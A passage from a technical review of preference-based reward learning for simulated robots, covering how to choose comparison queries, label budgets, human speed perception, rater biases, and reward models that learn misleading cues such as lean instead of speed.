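Kharyal and colleagues use a related rule for ratings. Their program keeps the 50 most recent attempts and takes some clips from those the reward model scores highly and the rest from lower-scoring ones. Half the time the clip is the highest-scoring stretch of the attempt, and otherwise it is a random stretch. The program also asks more questions early in training. In two of three test domains, removing both the clip rule and the question schedule made little difference. Either one alone maintained performance, and using both improved it slightly more. The same question schedule made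 the rival comparison methods worse, so it is not a safe default for every system.

#### Planning to see something informative

The methods above choose among clips that already exist. UBP2 also changes what the agent does, so that it produces clips worth asking about. It trains several copies of three models. One predicts the reward, one predicts how the robot will move, and one predicts the reward still to come after the end of a plan. Before each action, the program imagines 512 possible sequences of 7 or 11 actions and scores each one roughly as

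$$\text{predicted reward} + \text{predicted later value} + \text{bonuses for uncertainty}$$

The planner refines the best action sequences, carries out the first action of the result, and plans again. The uncertainty bonuses send the robot into situations where its models disagree. Once the answers run out, an ordinary learned policy replaces the planner.

UBP2 also chooses pairs by its own rule. It adds the copies' average probability that the first clip wins to the spread of their predictions, and selects the pairs with the highest sums. Nabail and colleagues describe this as favouring promising and uncertain behaviour, but the formula depends only on the difference between the two clips, so a pair of excellent clips scores no higher than a pair of poor ones with the same difference. The rule can also favour questions with obvious answers. A pair scores 1.0 if every copy gives the first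 clip a probability of 1.0 of winning, but only about 0.7 if three copies predict 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

Even so, the rule for choosing pairs helped. Success averaged over the whole of training was 76.1% for the full system, 69.3% without the rule, and 62.6% with all the uncertainty features removed. Two other methods, which do not plan, scored 60.8% and 61.6%. One of them, RUNE, gives the agent a bonus for visiting situations where the reward models' predictions differ. Faster learning raises these averages, so the final agents did not necessarily differ by as much.

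In the test closest to teaching speed, where the agent had to learn Cheetah running from camera images, the competing methods that do not plan beat UBP2. Nabail and colleagues also used clips of only ten steps. A script can judge clips that short, but Kharyal and colleagues found that people needed more than 50 steps to judge Hopper.

#### When random pairs are enough

Random pairs should do about as well as carefully chosen ones when the collection of clips already covers the whole range of a property and the property is easy to recognise. Speed meets both conditions once a character can move at many speeds, because two random clips will usually differ visibly. Early in training, when most clips show the character on the floor, a random pair rarely gives any information about speed. The designer can wait, choose pairs more carefully, or start the agent off with more varied behaviour.

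### Other ways of asking

A rater can do more than choose between two clips. The table gives the maximum information each kind of answer could carry, assuming the rater never errs and all answers are equally likely.

| Question | Clips to watch | Bits per answer | Bits per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two? | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Which of two, or a tie? | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Which is the best of 4? | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
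| Which is the best of 16? | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Put 4 in order | 4 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Rate one from 1 to 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Answers from people contain less information than answers from scripted raters. The time people take to answer also depends on more than the number of clips, because someone who ranks four clips has to remember them or watch them again.

#### Best of several

In language model training, raters often pick the best of $N$ candidates. The program then pairs the winner with a random loser or with the worst candidate. Pukdee and colleagues show that a larger $N$ widens the gap between the scores the model should learn, which makes ordering mistakes less likely, but also concentrates the comparisons on a few top items.

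The second effect matters for speed. If raters pick the fastest of 16 random clips, the winner comes from the slower half of the collection only when all 16 do, which happens once in 65,536 draws. A designer who wants a brisk walk needs comparisons between two slow clips, and the data would contain almost none. With ordinary random pairs, one comparison in four is between two clips from the slower half.

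Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when they are plentiful. On text, 2,048 labels with $N = 16$ gave a reward model the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs. On artificial data with 131,072 labels, accuracy was up to ten percentage points higher with $N = 2$ than with $N = 8$.

Using fewer labels does not necessarily save rater time. The paper gives $\log_2 N$ as the number of comparisons needed to find the best of $N$ in a knockout tournament, but that is the number of rounds. The number of comparisons is $N - 1$, because every candidate except the winner has to lose once. For $N = 16$, each label takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 labels take 30,720, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs they replaced. Taking in 16 moving figures at once is also much harder than glancing over 16 pictures.

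Another of the paper's recommendations applies more directly to clips. The learned gap between two items grows faster with $N$ when more of the candidates fall between them, so if the difference between 2 and 3 m/s matters most, the collection should contain many clips at speeds in between.

#### Full rankings

A ranking can train a reward model through the Plackett–Luce formula, which treats it as a series of choices. The rater picks the best clip, then the best of the rest, and so on. For 1.5-second clips at 4, 3 and 2 m/s, with total scores of 6, 4.5 and 3, the probability of the correct order is

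$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + e^{4.5} + e^{3}} \times \frac{e^{4.5}}{e^{4.5} + e^{3}} \approx 0.79 \times 0.82 \approx 0.64$$

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared rankings with pairs, using the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna as the rater. The model ranked three, four or five still images of a robot arm by how far the task had progressed. Each method used four questions per training round, and each setting had five runs. The table shows final success rates.

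| Method | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Task's true reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise comparisons, so the runs with rankings had ten times as many comparisons as the runs with pairs. They did better on one task and worse on two. Katkuri and colleagues also split the same rankings into pairs and trained on those with the Bradley–Terry formula. This made no significant difference on any task after correction for the number of tests. With five runs per setting and standard errors of up to 22 points, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either method.

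A single ranking of three images per round on Drawer Open cut the number of calls to the model from 728 to 182, but average success was only 49%, and one of the five runs never succeeded. The study provides little evidence about how long people would take to rank clips, and none about an agent's speed, which a still image can't show.

#### Ratings

Kharyal and colleagues gave the rating and comparison methods the same number of answers, but a person would have had to watch twice as many clips to give the comparisons. The advantage they found for ratings would be larger if measured per clip watched.

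People were far less uniform than the script, though. The eight participants each gave 100 ratings per task and used from 4 to 12 rating levels. Some used a level for only one clip, and participants often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards. They reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but no group made comparisons, so the workloads of the two methods can't be compared.

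#### Grouping similar clips

A rater can also answer many questions at once by grouping similar items and ranking the groups. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) showed the user a map of 2,000 moments from the agent's behaviour, with similar ones close together. The user hovers over points to see their images, draws a loop around each of several groups, and puts the groups in order. The program then treats every image in a higher group as better than every image in a lower one, so five groups of 40 images would produce 16,000 comparisons.

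In the longer tests, teaching a robot arm to reach a point took 1,330 seconds of rater time with groups and 3,345 with pairs. Teaching Cheetah to stand on its head took 1,800 seconds with groups and 12,489 with pairs. Scripts did the rating in both methods. To estimate rater time, Zhang and colleagues timed a real person doing the grouping and assumed three seconds for each pair. In a small check on two tasks, a real person taught the agent about as well as the grouping script, or better.

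This interface showed single images, so it could teach posture but not speed, which would require a map of short clips. Comparing groups of clips in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* took about two seconds of work per resulting pair, though pairs from the same groups provide partly the same information.

### Varied early behaviour and rescored experience

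PEBBLE's early exploration and its rescoring of old experience save answers whatever the form of the question. The agent explores for a reward based on unfamiliarity:

$$r = \log(\text{distance to the } k\text{-th nearest situation already visited})$$

A situation here is a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities. Lying still earns a small bonus because the agent has been in that situation many times, while a new posture or speed earns a larger one. But the bonus applies to any unfamiliar movement, so it doesn't guarantee a good range of walking speeds, and the designer still has to look at the clips.

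The other saving comes from reusing old experience. The 2017 system learned only from the agent's latest attempts, partly because the reward model kept changing. PEBBLE stores all past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Each step is stored with a reward from the version of the model in use at the time. If early versions rewarded a forward lean by mistake, the agent would keep learning to lean from those rewards even after the raters had corrected the model. PEBBLE prevents this by rescoring the stored steps with the updated model, so every new answer can also change what the agent learns from all its past experience.

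In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues gave both of their methods early exploration and disagreement sampling, and PEBBLE still did better in most environments. PEBBLE's remaining advantage must come from reusing rescored experience or from other differences between the two learning algorithms.

Later methods build on this design. SURF adds semi-supervised learning and data augmentation, so the reward model also trains on unlabelled pairs and altered copies of labelled clips. Katkuri and colleagues used PEBBLE's exploration for the first 18 of their 200 rounds and rescored old experience in every later round.

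### PAWS: learning from whole clips

Answers can also go to waste when the agent learns from the scores. Most systems score single steps, but many sets of step scores add up to the same total for a clip, so the model can order every clip correctly and still credit the wrong steps.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid this by using the scores only for whole clips. Their system works from a fixed collection of recordings. It first learns a total score $A$ for each clip from the comparisons. It then trains the agent to imitate the actions in the recordings, giving each clip the weight

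$$w = e^{A/\lambda}$$

A clip counts about 2.7 times as much as one whose score is lower by $\lambda$. The agent copies only a handful of clips if $\lambda$ is very small, and good and bad clips alike if it is very large. The program sets $\lambda$ so that a chosen share of the clips, 10% or 30%, effectively contributes.

With 500 scripted answers, PAWS averaged a success rate of 78% on ten robot-arm tasks. Applying the same learned scores step by step gave 63–67%. The best rival method reached 73.5%, and plain imitation 57%. With only 50 answers, the differences were small. PAWS reached about 51%, the best rival 50% and imitation 46%.

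On HalfCheetah, a running robot, 500 answers gave a return of 1,483, compared with 1,085 for imitation, which copies everything in the recordings. With 50 answers, one version of PAWS scored 1,063 and the other 810, while imitation scored 1,019. So with 50 answers, the agent ran little or no better than it did with imitation. Even with 500 answers, it scored well below the best policy in the recordings, which scored 2,499.

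The method gives every action in a clip the same weight, so it suits clips of steady quality. The test recordings were steady because each came from a single policy. A clip in which a runner sprints and then stumbles would be harder to use, because the agent would copy both equally.

#### The check with ten people

Taranovic and colleagues also recruited ten people from outside the author team. Each compared 50 pairs of videos for each of two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. The videos played side by side, and raters could not choose a tie. For each method, the researchers trained a separate agent on each person's answers, so the results show how much the outcome varies between raters as well as between runs.

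| Method | Button Press | Door Open |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 45% | 74% |
| Best rival | 55% | 77% |
| PAWS, transformer version | 57% | 82% |
| PAWS, simpler network | 56% | 86% |

PAWS scored highest on both tasks, but it clearly beat most other methods only on the door task. On the button task, it led the next-best method by at most two points.

On the door task, PAWS did better with people's answers than with 50 scripted ones, which had given it a success rate of only 65–70%. But plain imitation also rose, from 48% to 74%, and both methods fell on the button task. The two sets of results therefore differ in some way that affects every method, so they don't show that people taught the door task better than the script. The figures are also success rates of agents and don't measure how often the ten people agreed with the script or with one another.

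### Label budgets across studies

| Study and task | What the rater judged | Answers | Rater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, eight robot tasks | Two 1.5-second clips | 700 | People | Nearly as good as the built-in reward |
| Christiano and colleagues, seven Atari games | Two 1.7-second clips | 5,500 | People | Usually similar to scripted answers or slightly worse |
| *PEBBLE*, Hopper backflip | Two short clips | 50 | Person | Learned the backflip |
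| Merk and colleagues, drone loop | Two 1.25-second clips | 1,000 | Person | Flew the loop outside the simulator |
| Dong and colleagues, five properties of Walker | Two 3-second clips | 4,000 | People | Viewers sorted 94% of video sets correctly |
| Kharyal and colleagues, Hopper | One clip of up to 200 steps | 100 ratings | People | Better than an earlier rating method |
| Zhang and colleagues, Cheetah on its head | Two still images | About 4,160 | Script | Best result from pairs |
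| Katkuri and colleagues, Drawer Open | Two still images | 728 | AI model | 89% success |
| Nabail and colleagues, Door Open | Two 10-step clips | 2,000 | Script | 71% success, averaged over training |
| Taranovic and colleagues, Door Open | Two 64-step clips | 500 | Script | 96–98% success at its peak |
| Taranovic and colleagues, Door Open | Two 64-step clips | 50 per person | People | 82–86% success at its peak |

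The Door Open rows show why these figures can't be ranked. PAWS got a much better result than UBP2 with a quarter of the answers, but its agent learned from recordings that included a policy that opened the door every time, while UBP2's agent started from nothing. The UBP2 figure also includes the early part of training, when the agent usually failed. Clip length differed too, so 500 PAWS answers covered 64,000 steps of behaviour, while 2,000 for UBP2 covered only 40,000.

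Researchers also chose most of the budgets in advance rather than finding the smallest that would work. Nabail and colleagues based theirs on common practice, and their method still worked when they cut the budget on two tasks. The rows for human raters include both strangers and researchers who knew what the algorithm needed. One answer can be anything from a rough choice between two images to a rating of a long clip.

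### A budget for one speed setting

Suppose a designer wants a speed setting for one walking character, as in AlignDiff, and can't get the speed from the simulator. The closest evidence is Dong and colleagues' test on Walker, in which 800 human labels gave a speed model almost the same accuracy as 3,200. The budget below assumes that:

- the character is about as complex as Walker;
- the clips are all two seconds long, use the same camera, and cover every speed the designer might want;
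- the rater answers "Which is faster?" and can call a tie;
- each answer takes five seconds, the top of the 3–5 second range in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

| Purpose | New clips | Pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the speed model | 400 | 800 | 67 minutes |
| Testing it on unseen clips | 100 | 200 | 17 minutes |
| Repeating pairs with the sides swapped | 0 | 100 | 8 minutes |
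| **Total** | **500** | **1,100** | **92 minutes** |

The 500 clips total about 17 minutes of recorded movement, and each appears in four different pairs on average. It would be reasonable to choose pairs at random and add some pairs of neighbouring speeds around the paces that matter most. The 200 test pairs would measure the model's accuracy to within about four percentage points, and the repeats would show whether a rater is guessing or favours one side of the screen.

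The time per answer is the least certain figure. The work would take 55 minutes at three seconds per answer and just over two hours at seven seconds, which is close to the pace in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*. Breaks, instructions and training the agent would take additional time.

A designer who wants only one fixed pace might need far fewer answers. In Guan and colleagues' tests, the ordinary preference method took an average of 85 to 162 scripted comparisons per target in the three domains where it usually worked, or 7 to 14 minutes at five seconds each. An adjustable setting, which took 1,100 pairs, would therefore need fewer answers in total only if the designer wanted more than about 7 to 13 different paces. For a property like how human the walk looks, 800 labels were clearly too few in Dong and colleagues' test, and 3,200 training pairs would take nearly four and a half hours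 at five seconds each.

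## Studies of whether raters and reward models track the intended behaviour

Any estimate of how many comparisons are needed to teach speed assumes that raters can see which clip is faster. Vision researchers have measured this ability, but usually with patches of moving dots, which lack the cues to speed that an agent's legs and posture provide.

### How small a speed difference people can see

Danilova, Takahashi and Mollon (2020), in *How does the human visual system compare the speeds*, showed 19 people two patches of dots at once, too briefly for them to look from one to the other. Participants picked the faster patch 79% of the time when it moved about 1.4 times as fast as the other. The distance between the patches made little difference in further tests with five trained observers, so showing clips side by side is reasonable.

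Manning, Thomas and Braddick (2018), in *Can speed be judged independent of direction?*, found that people judged speed somewhat better when displays lasted 0.3 seconds. To be right 84% of the time, people needed an average speed difference of 20% when the patches' directions were 45 degrees apart and 28% when they were 90 degrees apart.

People are worse at noticing a change of speed within one display than a difference in speed between two. *Speed change discrimination for motion in depth* cites a threshold as low as 6% for two speeds in separate displays, but around 30% for a change within a single one. A rater could easily miss a runner slowing by 25% partway through a clip.

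Danilova and colleagues also found that people do worst at low speeds, and that above these the required factor is roughly constant. This affects the scores that a reward model learns. The earlier worked example treated 2 against 3 m/s and 3 against 4 m/s as equally easy, but if the ratio is what counts, the second pair is harder. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to answers from such a rater would give a clip at speed $v$ a total score of about

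$$S = 4 \ln v$$

because a factor of 1.4 then produces a gap of 1.35, and a gap of 1.35 produces a probability of 0.79. The score rises by 1.6 between 2 and 3 m/s but by only 0.7 between 5 and 6 m/s. The order of the speeds is still correct. But a designer who sets the target halfway between the scores for 2 and 6 m/s will get about 3.5 m/s instead of 4.

The same formula predicts that an attentive, unbiased rater will pick the faster clip 87% of the time on average if a program draws both speeds in each pair uniformly from 0 to 6 m/s. People who watch a whole clip of a moving body may well do better than people who glimpse dots, as AlignDiff's crowdworkers seem to have done with Walker.

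### What distorts the judgement

The camera probably affects raters' judgements of speed most. A still camera shows the character's speed as movement across the screen, but when the camera follows the character, speed shows only in the legs and the passing background. The closest laboratory equivalent to a following camera is judging self-motion from the flow of a scene, for which *Speed change discrimination for motion in depth* cites average thresholds of 24% to 49%. *A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral and depth motion* notes from a range of earlier studies that movement towards or away from the viewer is harder to judge than sideways movement. Zoom can also mislead raters, because a character filmed from twice as far away crosses the screen at half the speed.

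Direction has a smaller effect. Manning and colleagues found that comparisons were about 20% less precise when the two directions differed, at least when one patch moved upwards, and that diagonal movement tended to look faster than horizontal or vertical movement. Danilova and colleagues saw little difference between same and different directions. A designer may as well have every character run the same way, since this takes no extra work.

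Large objects seem to move more slowly than small ones at the same speed, so a rater may underestimate a giant's speed compared with a child's. According to *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, this illusion disappeared in one experiment when researchers put small dots on the front of the objects to draw viewers' eyes there.

The background can also affect how fast something looks. *The “Spinner” Illusion* describes a ring of dots that seems to turn faster when it contains more dots. A finely tiled floor might make a runner look faster than a coarsely tiled one when the camera follows the runner, although this extrapolates from rings of dots. Rossi, Montanaro and de’Sperati (2018) note in *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips* that low contrast can make movement look slower. In their experiments, people adjusted the playback speed of everyday videos until it looked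 right. The true speed usually looked too slow, by an average of 2% for a walk along a crowded street and 32% for waves on a beach. The size of the display made no difference, which is reassuring if raters use different screens.

People generally have a weak sense of absolute speed. *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies* (Kobayashi and Motoyoshi, 2019) found that viewers accepted the speed of most of 22 films even when it was wrong by up to a factor of two. They were much less tolerant when the film showed a human body moving or an object falling. Raters should therefore be better at judging the speed of a humanoid character, though this may not extend to a one-legged hopping robot.

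#### Clip length and what the rater has just seen

The dot experiments suggest that a third of a second is long enough to compare steady speeds. Raters need longer to judge a walking figure's speed if they go by the rhythm of its legs. In *Adaptation reveals sensory and decision components* (Mather and Parsons, 2018), the walking figures took 1.27 seconds to complete a full step cycle at a natural pace and 2.64 seconds at the slow pace. A clip of 1.5 seconds would show a full cycle of the natural walk but little more than half of the slow one.

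Raters' judgements of speed can still be biased when clips are cut to equal length. *An Empirical Explanation of the Speed-Distance Effect* (Wojtach, Sung and Purves, 2009) studies how apparent speed varies with the distance an object crosses in the image, and in clips of equal length a faster runner always crosses more. *Dilation and Constriction of Subjective Time Based on Observed Walking Speed* (Karşılar, Kısa and Balcı, 2018) found that faster walking makes a display seem to last longer, so raters who time a run in their heads would tend to underestimate the fast runner's speed. Rossi and colleagues found no correlation between judged speed and judged duration, so this second bias may be limited to raters who deliberately count.

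Recent viewing changes what pace looks normal. In each of Mather and Parsons's experiments, five people watched walking figures made of dots for 30 seconds. An ordinary pace looked too fast after slow walkers and too slow after fast ones, and the pace that seemed natural shifted by an average of 25%. *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions* reports the same kind of shift with videos of real walkers and runners. When Mather and Parsons instead asked which of two displays was closer to a natural pace, the shift fell to 12%, so perhaps half of the original effect came from how people used the words "slow" and "fast" rather than from what they saw.

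This is another argument for comparisons over ratings. A shift that affects both clips equally does not change their order, so it should not change the answer to "Which is faster?" A preference for a brisk walk is more likely to change, because after raters watch several sprints, a walk must be faster to look brisk. Mixing slow and fast pairs in random order should limit the drift.

### Volunteers who timed a runner off the screen

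In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence from clips of agents. A language model writes six reward formulas as code, and the program trains an agent on each. A volunteer watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst, and the language model writes new formulas in response. After five rounds, the volunteer chooses an overall winner.

In two of the tasks, a humanoid and a four-legged robot had to run as fast as possible. Volunteers compared how long the robots took to cover the same distance and looked at their posture. In one volunteer's first round, the six humanoids had hidden task scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer first ruled out the two lowest-scoring robots, which mostly spun around, and then judged the others by how soon they left the view. The volunteer correctly eliminated the robots that scored 2.74 and 2.52, but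 chose the one that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94.

Yu and colleagues blame the slightly different directions in which the two robots ran, but that may not be the whole explanation. If the score is proportional to speed and both robots started equally far from the edge of the picture, the faster one would have had to veer by about 40 degrees to leave at the same moment as the slower one. On the same assumption about the score, it was only 1.31 times as fast, and the people who watched dots often missed differences of that size. In the fourth round, the volunteer again passed over the best robot, this time for one that scored 7% less.

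Despite these mistakes, the chosen robot's score rose from 4.52 to 6.98 over the five rounds. But the best humanoid from the trials with people scored 8.39, barely more than the 8.31 that the language model achieved without feedback, while scripted choices led to 9.23. People's choices helped more on the four-legged robot, which scored 11.14, compared with 9.35 without feedback and 12.04 with scripted choices.

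### Preventing mistakes before they happen

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, tried to make raters reliable before using their answers. They hired about 100 crowdworkers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. Each worker received a description of the task and the standard of judgement, and five examples the researchers had labelled and explained in detail. For Atari games, the researchers also asked workers to play for at least ten minutes first, twice as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did.

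The team then filtered the labels in two rounds. It used a small set of expert answers to find and discard inaccurate work. It also inspected labels as they came in and improved the task description when it saw a common problem.

To measure the effect, experts labelled 300 clips of a simulated car turning left at a junction. Five crowdworkers each labelled 100 clips in each of three conditions. They were least accurate with only the description and more accurate with the worked examples. Their accuracy was highest, at 98% agreement with the experts, when they had the filters as well.

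That figure somewhat overstates how well the filters work, because they remove labels that disagree with experts and the test then measures agreement with experts. The test also used a driving task, so it doesn't show how much playing a game helps.

Some of the instructions required finer speed judgements than people can make by eye. In the left-turn task, if both cars finished safely or both failed, workers had to choose the car with the higher average speed, unless the speeds differed by less than 0.2 m/s, when they could call the pair equal. The trained cars averaged about 10 m/s, so 0.2 m/s is a 2% difference, well below every threshold in the perception studies. Unless the screen displayed the speeds, workers could only guess on the closest pairs. The rule for straight roads was more realistic because it put speed ahead of lane choice only when the difference exceeded 3 m/s.

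### When people and scripts disagree

How often people agree with a script or a written standard depends heavily on the question.

| Question | Standard | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which Walker is faster? (Dong and colleagues) | Speed in the simulator | 97%, without "equal" answers |
| Which Atari clip is better? (Ibarz and colleagues) | Game score | 90–95% |
| Which drone flight is better? (Merk and colleagues) | A reward that the rater had written | 60.7%, without ties |

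Strangers' judgements of speed matched the simulator's speeds far more often than one expert's judgements of quality matched the expert's own formula. The pairs also differed in difficulty, so these rates can't be used to rank the raters.

Yuan and colleagues warn that scripted labels can mislead, citing the disagreements in *Preference Transformer*. In their own experiments, crowdworkers' labels led to higher average scores than scripted ones in all five Atari games. The margin was large in Breakout (33.5 compared with 3.0) and negligible in Enduro (191.5 compared with 189.5). With the most reliable learning algorithm, the two kinds of label worked about equally well on nine sets of recordings of walking, hopping and running robots.

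Raters can also disagree with a script deliberately. On the straight road, a car trained on crowdworkers' answers averaged 12.6 m/s, compared with 13.7 m/s for one trained on a handwritten reward. Yuan and colleagues describe the slower style as more conservative and closer to what people intend, and their instructions to the crowdworkers put safety first. However, the slower car completed the task in 62% of attempts, compared with 71% for the faster one.

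### Five checks on the answers

A designer who wants speed labels can check them in the following order. The first four checks need only the raters' answers, while the last needs a trained agent.

| Check | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with measured speed | Frequent choices of the slower clip | A bias confined to certain kinds of pair |
| The same pair again, with the sides swapped | Guessing, or a habit of choosing one side | Mistakes that a rater makes every time |
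| Agreement between raters | One person's unusual reading of the question | Illusions that everyone shares |
| Pairs with known answers | Inattention and misunderstood instructions | Errors on pairs harder than the known ones |
| Blind sorting of the trained agent's clips | An agent that does not do what the raters meant | Shared illusions, and the stage at which training failed |

Showing a rater the same pair twice helps to interpret the first check. If a rater agrees with measured speed on 85% of pairs, and each answer has an independent 15% chance of being wrong, the rater will give the same answer twice on about 75% of pairs ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$). This figure rises when errors cluster on close pairs, and is about 82% for the unbiased rater modelled on the dot experiments. A rater who gives the same answer 95% of the time but is right only 85% of the time must be repeating mistakes, and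 the designer should look for what the misjudged pairs have in common.

If two raters err independently, each with a 15% chance, they will both be wrong on only about 2% of pairs. If they are both wrong on 10%, they probably share an illusion or have both misread the question.

Pairs with known answers are most useful for catching inattentive raters. Manning and colleagues included trials in which one patch moved twice as fast as the other, and they excluded six people who got at least 10% of these wrong. Such easy pairs won't expose a size illusion or a preference for a particular posture. Detecting those biases requires some pairs in which the slower character is smaller, leans further or runs diagonally.

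In blind sorting, viewers rank clips without knowing which setting produced each one, as they did for AlignDiff. Yuan and colleagues ran a small version in which they set Walker to three levels of human-like movement. All five viewers identified the most human-like video, and four identified the least human-like. When the property is speed, the designer should also measure the character's speed in each clip, because viewers who share the raters' illusion will sort a leaning character as a fast one.

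#### How 85% agreement can hide a bias

Suppose a rater judges speed mainly by how far a runner leans forward. In most clips the faster runner does lean further, so the rater is usually right. The results on 200 test pairs might look like this:

| Pairs | Number | Correct answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster runner leans further | 160 | 158 | 99% |
| Slower runner leans further | 40 | 12 | 30% |
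| **All pairs** | **200** | **170** | **85%** |

The rater's overall accuracy is close to the 87% expected of an attentive, unbiased rater. The bias is visible only when the pairs are split by whether lean and speed conflicted. In the 40 pairs where they did, the rater chose the slower runner 28 times. Even a rater who tossed a coin would get 12 or fewer of the 40 right less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

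Although the rater was right 85% of the time, training on these answers would favour a reward model that measures lean over one that measures speed. A model that scored clips by their true speed would match 170 of the rater's answers. A model that scored only lean would match the 158 correct answers in the first row and the 28 wrong ones in the second, a total of 186, or 93%. More answers from the same rater would only strengthen this bias towards lean.

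### A reward model that matches every answer

A reward model can learn the wrong feature even from perfect raters. Suppose that in every recorded clip, the runner leans forward 5 degrees for each metre per second of speed. Let the reward model score a clip as

$$a v + b \ell$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\ell$ is the lean in degrees. Because $\ell = 5v$ in all the clips, every choice of $a$ and $b$ for which $a + 5b = 1$ gives the same scores. One choice is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which rewards speed alone. Another is $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$.

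Both reward models give a score of 6 to a runner moving at 6 m/s with a 30-degree lean. But the second gives a score of 9 to a figure that stands still, bent forward at 90 degrees. Testing the model on more clips from the same collection would not reveal the difference, since speed and lean go together there too. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of clips matches a person's, would miss it too. A trained agent would probably exploit the flaw, as agents in the Atari experiments exploited a frozen reward model.

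#### Experiments on causal confusion

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure in three simulated tasks. They trained each reward model on 52,326 scripted comparisons, far more than people would normally give, and tested it on unseen pairs. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

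| Task for a robot arm | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On the reaching task, the failing agent scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful one scored 3.4, so the agents had not simply failed to learn.

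The failing agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the reward model had given it a small positive weight. Spinning moved the joints far faster than anything in the recordings, so even that small weight produced a large score. In the test pairs, the same model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot continued past the mouth and behind the person's head.

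Tien and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching agent, and adding them back made it worse almost in proportion to their number. Larger networks did not reliably help. Label errors made the agents much worse, even though the reward models' accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%, so accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a reward model.

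Another failure occurred because the reward model for a feeding task could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent with the same limited view but given the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time. A reward model that receives only single frames of a runner would likewise have to estimate speed from features that tend to accompany it, such as lean or stride.

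These experiments used fixed recordings, so raters could not see the spinning arm and vote against it. Tien and colleagues recommend exploring the obvious remedy, which is to keep asking raters for comparisons during training. Penalising the agent for straying from the recorded behaviour made performance even worse.

#### Choosing questions that expose the wrong cue

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested whether choosing better comparisons can reduce reward confusion when the recordings are fixed. They built six small grid worlds with misleading cues. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Most recordings show the agent stopping at the goal, so calm water seems to earn the reward.

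IMPEC keeps a ranked list of clips. It estimates which new clip's place in the list would be most informative about the reward model, then collects comparisons until it finds that place. The place implies how the new clip compares with every other clip in the list, so a few comparisons produce many labels.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, although every method did badly on one of them. In a world with lava to avoid, IMPEC averaged 17.7 and ordinary preference learning averaged 8.7, mainly because the model learned the wrong cue in fewer of IMPEC's runs. Each result averages only five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method may also work poorly with error-prone raters, because one wrong answer can put a clip in the wrong place and create many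 false labels.

### CRED: changing the world to separate the cues

Choosing questions cleverly achieves nothing if speed and lean go together in every available clip. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, generate new behaviour and also alter the environment in which it takes place. Their system assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of listed features and keeps track of which weights fit the answers so far. For each question, it works as follows:

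1. It proposes a change to the environment, such as stronger wind or a different arrangement of objects.
2. It samples several sets of weights that fit the answers but differ widely from one another.
3. It works out how the agent would behave in that environment if each set were correct.
4. It calculates which two of these behaviours would make the rater's answer most informative.
5. It repeats the process for other environments and shows the rater the best pair overall.

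For the runner, one set of weights might reward only speed and another only forward lean. The first would produce a sprint and the second a figure leaning as far forward as it can, so a single answer to "Which is faster?" would do much to distinguish the two sets. On flat ground in still air, the second figure might fall before it leaned very far. A strong headwind could hold it up, and the system searches for changes to the environment like this one.

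Tung and colleagues tested CRED on landing a spacecraft, carrying a cup over a table of objects, and choosing a delivery route. Ten simulated users per task answered the questions. The final correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.998 for the spacecraft, 0.979 for the cup and 0.906 for the route. Removing either the altered environments or the sampled weights made learning slower or less accurate.

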